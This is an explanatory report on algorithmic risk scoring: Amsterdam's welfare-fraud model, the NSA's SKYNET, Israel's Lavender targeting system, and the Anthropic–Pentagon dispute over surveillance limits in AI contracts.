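On the test data, the correction evened out wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model outperformed the caseworkers by 20% in the city's internal accuracy test. But the gap in precision widened, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts.

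The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. It flagged more people than before, and they were about as likely to deserve an investigation as the people caseworkers chose. The bias in its errors had also reversed, so it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. Staff had judged over half of the training files worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have prevented the extra flags. Nobody has a firm explanation for the reversed bias, though chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, chance would produce a 22% gap about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 30%, chance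 would be an unlikely explanation.

In November 2023 the official responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the team could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

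### Whether the caseworkers did better

The evidence that the model was no better than caseworkers is thin, and the two published accounts of the pilot disagree. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could not compare the two. If so, that finding relies on caseworkers' results from another period, with other applicants.

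At the same success rate as caseworkers, the model's extra flags would have led to more errors being found and more people being investigated without cause. If 40% of flags are justified, 100 investigations find 40 faulty applications and trouble 60 people needlessly, while 150 find 60 and trouble 90. The extra flags were a failure for a city that wanted fewer investigations, but they don't show that caseworkers judged applications more accurately.

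The city's own test found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups affected by the corrected model's errors in the pilot. City staff also set the standard for measuring errors by deciding which applications had deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation.

Amsterdam has gone back to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this also means choosing a biased process. The city has promised a report on bias in its human decisions but has postponed it several times. People were choosing targets badly long before models were used. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly noted a male friend's visits. She fought the decision in court and won.

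Caseworkers have the advantage that a citizen can ask them why they were suspicious. But Engstrom's argument that bias is easier to find in a single model holds here, since Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model.

### Denmark, Sweden and France

Reports from other European countries also suggest bias, but their evidence is less direct. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported that Amnesty International had warned in November 2024 that Danish fraud algorithms put welfare recipients at risk of excessive monitoring and discrimination. In Sweden that month, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners found that the social insurance agency's model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse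 Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners are suing over claims that it discriminates against poor and disabled people. No agency in these countries has opened a model to outsiders as fully as Rotterdam did.

### The Dutch call for a halt in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after the childcare scandal, called for an end to current data-driven profiling by public bodies. It wants the government to prove that a system works and does not discriminate before using one again. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission also cited the student finance agency DUO, which disproportionately checked students with a migration background when looking for those who wrongly claimed the grant for living away from home.

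Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee and had earlier warned about the old files behind Smart Check, proposes checking random samples or, where possible, everybody. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), he says research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling. Rotterdam's figures don't support that, because its model found about 50% more breaches than random sampling. But the gain was small, and it came from concentrating investigations on people such as Sara and Yusef. Random sampling spreads investigations evenly and shows how common breaches are. Checking everyone also treats all applicants alike, but it is a serious intrusion on their privacy. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home.

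NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reported that the commission acknowledged a halt would be hard on the agencies. Twelve days after the commission's report, Dutch News' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reported that agencies would not have to test for discrimination.

### What the EU AI Act requires of benefit scoring

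The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. Smart Check scored people by their assets and past claims, which is profiling, so an agency could not claim the exemption by arguing that the system only chose whom to investigate.

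Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, and may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so if other data is not enough. Before using such a system, public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it. These duties address much of what went wrong in the childcare case, where nobody assessed the risks in advance and the official reviewing a file could not see the reasons for its score. They would have made less difference in Amsterdam, which took most of these steps voluntarily and still could not make its model fair.

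The European Commission's proposed delay to the Act's high-risk rules would also apply to benefit scoring. An opinion on the Dutch parliament's website (Staten-Generaal, 2026) objects that the Commission skipped an impact assessment by calling the changes technical. The Act as adopted gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already had in use into compliance.

Since February 2025, a stricter rule in the Act has banned scoring people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from. Discrimination through risk profiling, with examples from social security, drew particular attention in the Dutch regulator's consultation on the ban, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*. Checking a claimant's declared income against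 tax records would hardly count as social scoring. Searching someone's home because of a score that included the length of their last relationship comes much closer, but no court has had to decide because Rotterdam stopped using its model more than three years before the ban took effect.

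## Israel's Lavender system and the marking of suspected militants

Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to officers who used it, rated the people of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In a war, high scores can help an army decide whom to kill, while in Rotterdam they could bring investigators to someone's home. The Israeli military says Lavender is only a database. No outsider has tested it the way journalists tested Rotterdam's model. Outsiders know more about the design of an older American program with a similar purpose, because slides describing it leaked.

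### SKYNET's search for couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used a program called SKYNET to look for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of top secret slides dated June 2012, describes how the program searched metadata from about 55 million phones in Pakistan. Metadata covers when and where people use their phones but not what they say. Software turned it into 80 measurements per phone, including how many cell towers the phone had connected to, because couriers travelled more than most people.

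The NSA had only seven known courier phones to learn from. It trained a model on six of them and a large random set of phones, then checked whether the model could find the seventh, repeating the test with each courier phone left out in turn. The model was a random forest, which uses many decision trees, as Rotterdam's did. The NSA assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

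To get more examples, analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%. The table shows both rates applied to 55 million phones, 200 of which are assumed, for illustration, to have belonged to couriers.

| | Seven courier phones | With the added phones |
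|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Innocent people's phones flagged | about 99,000 | about 4,400 |
| Couriers' phones flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) drew attention to the figure of 99,000. Couriers are so rare that even the better model would be wrong about 98% of the phones it flagged.

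The rates are also uncertain. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The added phones came from reports that mentioned couriers, but their owners may not have been couriers. Analysts had picked those phones partly for their travel patterns, which the model also measured.

According to Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, called the NSA's assessment "ridiculously optimistic" because a model needs testing on records it has never seen. The NSA did hold out each courier phone in turn, but the slides do not show clearly whether it also held out the random phones it used to measure false positives.

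The NSA also found that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. A random 500 would have included 0.64 monitored phones on average, so the agency concluded that it was "on the right track". But that average implies that the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 phones in Pakistan, so being monitored was weak evidence that a phone's owner was a courier.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda who worked for Al Jazeera. Nextgov noted that he was the broadcaster's Islamabad bureau chief and often travelled to conflict areas to report.

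### Whether SKYNET led to drone strikes

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) linked SKYNET to American drone strikes. It quoted a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". This is good evidence that phone records helped the United States choose targets, but it does not show that SKYNET's scores did.

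Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* replied that nobody outside the government knew what the NSA did with the scores, or whether it had since improved or dropped the program. US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000, so the government could not have been automatically killing everyone matched at the looser threshold. A high score may still have helped put some people on a list, but no public evidence settles that question.

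### How Lavender reportedly rated people

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing and later invading Gaza, where 2.3 million people lived. In *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used AI to choose targets. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI this way.

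According to the officers, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. It gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learns the traits that known members share, then looks for them in everyone else.

Nobody has published the list of traits. The closest guide is a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a very similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. Its examples of traits that could raise a rating include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Such traits are less useful for identifying militants in a war. Moving, for example, was no longer unusual after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern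 Gaza on 13 October 2023.

In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 presented a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was Lavender or used the same technology. The tool relied on positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where the developers know some of the people they are looking for but have no confirmed examples of people who are innocent.

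Suppose 100 people share the same pattern of phone use, and 20 of them are known militants. If the army already knows half of all militants, about 40 of the 100 are probably militants. If it knows only a quarter, the number is about 80. The method depends on an estimate of how many militants the army has missed. It also assumes that known militants resemble unknown ones. One officer said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so the known militants may have been mostly more senior, with different habits.

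### The figures from the officers

The main figures all come from the officers whom Abraham interviewed, and they concern the early weeks of the war.

| Reported figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| As many as 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Four officers |
| 90% accuracy in a sample of several hundred marked people | Officers, number not stated |
| About 20 seconds to approve each name | One officer, "B." |
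| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits |

Fortune (2024) and other outlets repeated the account, but their reports are not independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders could not fully judge the claims unless the military gave them access to its systems.

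About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 marked people, 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. If the sample had 400 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and the number wrongly marked could be from about 2,600 to 4,800.

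It is also unclear what the sample measured. Abraham describes it as a check of people's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says that the other 10% were not in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If the check counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as correct, the share who were fighters was lower than 90%.

B. spent the 20 seconds checking only whether the marked person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had made a mistake. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, which this check could not detect. Lavender also wrongly marked male relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

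Some officers defended the method. B., who had lost people on 7 October, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. Another officer argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior fighter. Both arguments deserve weight, but the army could have asked for a check longer than 20 seconds without leaving the judgment to a grieving soldier.

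### Finding the person at home

Lavender worked alongside other tools, including "Where's Daddy?", which tracked marked people through their phones and alerted officers when those people entered their family homes. The army then bombed the homes, usually at night. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other details.

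Phone tracking introduces its own errors. Lavender may correctly mark a man as a fighter, but a strike can still kill his brother instead if the brother now carries the phone. Human Rights Watch says that neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack.

Lavender's error rate also understates the harm to people who were not fighters, because strikes on homes can kill others inside. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and killed everyone inside, and Lavender had marked the right man 90% of the time, the strikes would kill 90 militants, ten wrongly marked men and 1,000 other people. Militants would make up about 8% of the dead. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has published how many people died in strikes on targets Lavender marked.

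Another system, called Habsora or "the Gospel", suggested buildings to attack. Fire Factory, which Sylvia (2025) dates to the 2021 fighting in Gaza, helped plan air strikes quickly. Another tool used the locations of more than a million phones to show how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Officers told journalists that the tool helped them decide what they could do in an area and which weapons to use. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, so a block full of people with dead phones could look empty.

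### The Israeli military's denial

In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

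According to the IDF's statement, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions. It says the military must weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and may not make this assessment for whole categories of target. The IDF also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

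IDF (2024), which the military updated in October 2026, describes the procedure in more detail. A trained analyst identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. A commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian questions. Analysts may not identify a person as a target solely because he is listed in Lavender. The IDF argues that such tools make analysis more precise, and that it needs them because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians.

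Most of this describes the rules, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be true if officers ignored the rules or followed them only formally. For example, an analyst who listens to a man's voice for a few seconds has consulted something besides Lavender, and the article sets no minimum for the independent check.

The claim that no AI system makes such predictions is harder to reconcile with the IDF's public record. Unit 8200's data science chief said at Tel Aviv University in 2023 that his team would "rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The denial could still be accurate if his tool was not Lavender and the army had stopped using it, but the IDF has not said so.

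In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Elliott suggests that the army built the tools to organise intelligence and then, under the pressure of October 2023, used them to validate targets. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied beneath the article that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources without enough scrutiny. Cox argued that it was just as reasonable to think that the IDF cared about the law and had used technology to improve its targeting.

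The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that senior IDF officers had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. The IDF told the Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians, according to NZ Herald.

### How a wider definition changes the count

According to Abraham's sources, before the war the army used the category of "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even if civilians were present. After 7 October it extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, which increased the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands without requiring any change to the software.

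B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers "attacked at a lower threshold", and that the figure of 37,000 was a peak that depended on "where you set the bar". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The invented figures below show how the same ratings can produce different lists.

| Lowest rating that gets a person marked | People marked | Fighters | Police and other Hamas employees | No link to Hamas | Share who are fighters | Share with any link to Hamas |
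|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 700 | 300 | 90% | 97% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 75% | 93% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 55% | 85% |

If an army checked a sample at a threshold of 80 and counted any link to Hamas as correct, it would report more than 90% accuracy even though a quarter of the people on its list were not fighters. Lowering the threshold to 70 would add 7,000 fighters and 13,000 other people to the list, and the earlier accuracy figure would no longer apply.

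The training data can also widen the definition of a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on civil servants' phone habits will give higher ratings to civilians with similar habits. Unlike a change of threshold, this changes the ratings, and an officer cannot detect the change by looking at the list.

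If Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, as the IDF says, a list of 37,000 is plausible, so its size alone does not show that the definition was too broad. The better test is how many people on the list were among those militants, and the only evidence of that is the sample the officers described.

### The law on whom an army may attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires armies to distinguish between fighters and civilians. According to a casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an army fighting an armed group may attack only the group's fighters and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and those civilians only while they do so. The IDF states much the same rule and gives Hamas's military wing as an example of an armed group. Under either version, a police officer is not a lawful target merely for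 being paid by a Hamas-run government.

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians. Israel has not signed the protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. But Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule probably part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

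Wolf uses the reported account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate, and argues that the duty applies at every stage:

- deciding which class of people the law allows the army to attack
- choosing a method and a set of traits for sorting people into that class
- sorting each person
- identifying and locating that person for the attack

Older targeting procedures usually need only one of the last two stages. A soldier who meets an armed man in enemy uniform does not need to know his name. When software picks a man out of a database, the army has to establish both that he is a fighter and that the person in the house is the same man, and an error at either stage can kill a civilian.

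"Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. An army may therefore consider how much a check would slow it down or how many real fighters the check would miss. The law sets no figure for how sure an army must be, and *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single fixed level of certainty for all attacks, so neither 90% accuracy nor a 20-second check is lawful or unlawful in itself.

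### Whether a 20-second check can be enough

A short approval could be lawful if careful work preceded it, since an officer may need very little time to sign off a file that analysts have spent hours preparing. Commanders also have to make some decisions in seconds, such as when their own troops are under fire. Cox added that a lawyer need not review every file, and that large-scale fighting leaves less time for review than the operations in Afghanistan did.

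According to the officers, the 20-second review was the only human check on whether a junior target was a militant. Harm to civilians was assessed separately. The reviewer checked that the target was male, but not whether Lavender had classified him correctly or whether he was the person using the phone. The men were at home, so the soldiers were not returning fire.

The delay from checking more carefully also seems modest. At 20 seconds a name, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in just over six days. Nobody has published how many analysts were available, and some fighters would have escaped in the meantime. Still, the army would have to show that the harm from this delay outweighed the lives a better check could have saved. If the officers' account is accurate, the brief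 check very probably did not meet the duty to verify.

Elliott made a related calculation from the air force's announcements that it had attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimated that about ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time and doubted that they could do so properly. His figures allow each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but not absurd. They provide little evidence of how officers reviewed Lavender's names, because they cover the days before the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists, and some of the targets were probably sites that the army had examined earlier.

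Attacking a fighter at home can be lawful, but the attacker must verify the target, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The officers said that the army applied a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike. A fixed limit could be compatible with that requirement if commanders still weighed each strike below it, but the officers said they did not.

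Human Rights Watch does not class Lavender as an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each attack. It argues that the military would violate the laws of war if it acted on Lavender's ratings without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians, and that this could amount to war crimes. It is less clear who would stand trial. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) list programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders and their superiors as people who could be tried, and argue that existing law is poorly suited to such cases.

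### Microsoft's withdrawal and newer systems

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had stored millions of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft opened a review and in September cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* by its president, Brad Smith. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reports that Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

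The immediate effect seems to have been small, since a state with money and engineers can take its work elsewhere, as with Anthropic's bans. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had backed up its data before losing access. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the IDF did not comment. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other products.

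The Israeli military has extended its use of such technology. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen software unit, told Ynetnews in *Seconds that save lives* that headquarters, pilots and ground troops all worked from the same data in a later campaign that included strikes in Iran and Lebanon. Shared data could prevent mistakes, for instance if a pilot sees a warning that an analyst has just entered, but it could also spread one analyst's error to everyone at once.

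The United States has added language models to its own targeting systems. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Hussain and Vincent cite investigations reporting that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, already used a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports. They say the extent of its use is unclear, and their report does not establish that the model played any part in choosing the school. A summary can also mislead in a way that a rating doesn't, because an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for a report it leaves out, such as the only one identifying a building as a school.

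## The dispute over "domestic surveillance" in Pentagon AI contracts

A language model that summarises intelligence about Iran can just as easily summarise records about Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over the limits a contract should place on the use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how much surveillance of Americans is already legal, which depends partly on what counts as a target under US law.

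### Whom intelligence law calls a target

The protections a person gets under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) depend on who and where they are. A U.S. person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States, or an association with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. To target a U.S. person, the government normally needs an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power.

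Section 702 of the act drops that requirement for foreigners abroad. Agencies may target non-U.S. persons they reasonably believe to be outside the country to gather foreign intelligence. The court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets, and a target need not have done anything wrong. Agencies may not target anyone they know to be in the United States, regardless of nationality. They also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages.

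Under this law, the target is the person whose communications an agency sets out to collect. People who write to the target are not targets, although the agency collects those messages too. Suppose the NSA targets a shipping agent in Istanbul who exchanges 1,000 emails a year, 100 of them with a cousin in Chicago. All 1,000 go into a database, where the FBI can later search for the cousin's messages and read them without a warrant, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation explained in an article on Techdirt. An FBI agent who searches for the cousin by name has singled her out in the ordinary sense, but the law still doesn't count her as a target.

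Such searches have reached well beyond suspected spies. According to a coalition letter on the site of Free Press, a media policy group, the FBI made hundreds of thousands of searches that broke court-ordered rules. It searched for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign and for 141 racial justice protesters. The Senate Republican Leader's office, which supports the programme, argues in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) that Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Agents now need a supervisor's approval to search, except in emergencies. The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI had adopted the new rules.

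### The secret ruling on search filters

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued an opinion that casts doubt on how much those rules cover. According to *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, the court objected to filters that let analysts find Americans' messages among the intercepted ones without taking legally required steps, such as getting approval and writing down their reasons. An analyst who filters a foreign target's messages down to one American correspondent reads the same emails as an analyst who searches for the American by name.

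A language model could make this problem worse. An analyst could ask it which people in a set of messages plan to attend a protest and get Americans' names without having typed any. The search rules depend on whether a search term identifies a U.S. person, so it is unclear whether they would cover such a question. No public evidence shows that an agency has used a model this way.

The opinion remains secret. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues in June that it describes serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman had asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but the administration did not. The law gives the government 180 days to release significant opinions. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*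 that this deadline passed on 13 September. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff called the delay illegal and gave the director of national intelligence and the attorney general until 6 November to explain it and name the officials responsible.

Congress has struggled to decide what to do with Section 702. It passed a 45-day extension at the end of April, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and then let the authority lapse in June, according to Fox News' *SEE IT*. Collection did not stop, because the court had approved another year of surveillance in its March ruling and the law lets existing approvals run until they expire. Members of both parties want the authority renewed, including Democratic senators such as Mark Warner who support renewal despite concerns about its risks.

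EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) criticized the proposals at the time for putting no real guardrails on warrantless, AI-powered surveillance. It pointed instead to three bills: the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the SAFE Act, and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Versions from earlier years would have required a warrant or similar court order before agents could read most Americans' messages gathered under Section 702.

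### Location and browsing data for sale

Agencies can also buy data about Americans without targeting anyone in FISA's sense. Many phone apps record where a phone goes and attach the record to an advertising number instead of a name. App companies sell these records to data brokers, who resell them to advertisers, investors and government agencies. Brokers sell browsing records in much the same way.

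In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a week of a person's location records from a phone company. The case concerned records a company had to hand over, and government lawyers have argued that it does not apply to records anyone can buy. In January 2024 Wyden published letters in which the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet use. That April the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

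A single location record reveals very little. Software has long been able to work out that a phone's owner probably lives where the phone is at night, but until recently it took a person to combine that address with a property register, a browsing history and a list of Sunday visits. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to do this for one phone. A city with 500,000 phones would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 analysts. If a model needs one minute per phone, 1,000 copies could finish in a little over eight hours. If the model links 2% of the phones to the wrong person, 10,000 people will have somebody else's movements on their file.

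Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this the centre of the company's case. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that, to the extent mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

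### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically or see what the Pentagon typed, so it relied on the Pentagon to honour them.

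In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", so the company was worried about the model's reliability as well as the law.

The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could hardly accept that during an operation. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

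Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

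President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology the next day. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A formal letter on 4 March cited a statute that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. According to Amodei's statement, the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

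### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws that required Anthropic to sue in different courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 rule on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Also at issue | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors | – |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks all three measures | 8 April: the D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation |
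| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Appeal against the March order paused until the Washington court ruled | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin's August ruling was about retaliation. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still have won by showing that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

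Lin found that the evidence suggested otherwise. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael had also warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government produced no evidence that the company could access a model after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it.

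The judge did not decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to monitor Americans, or whether buying their data is lawful. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it can replace Anthropic with a company that sets no limits. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling also left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

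The Washington court saw the dispute differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

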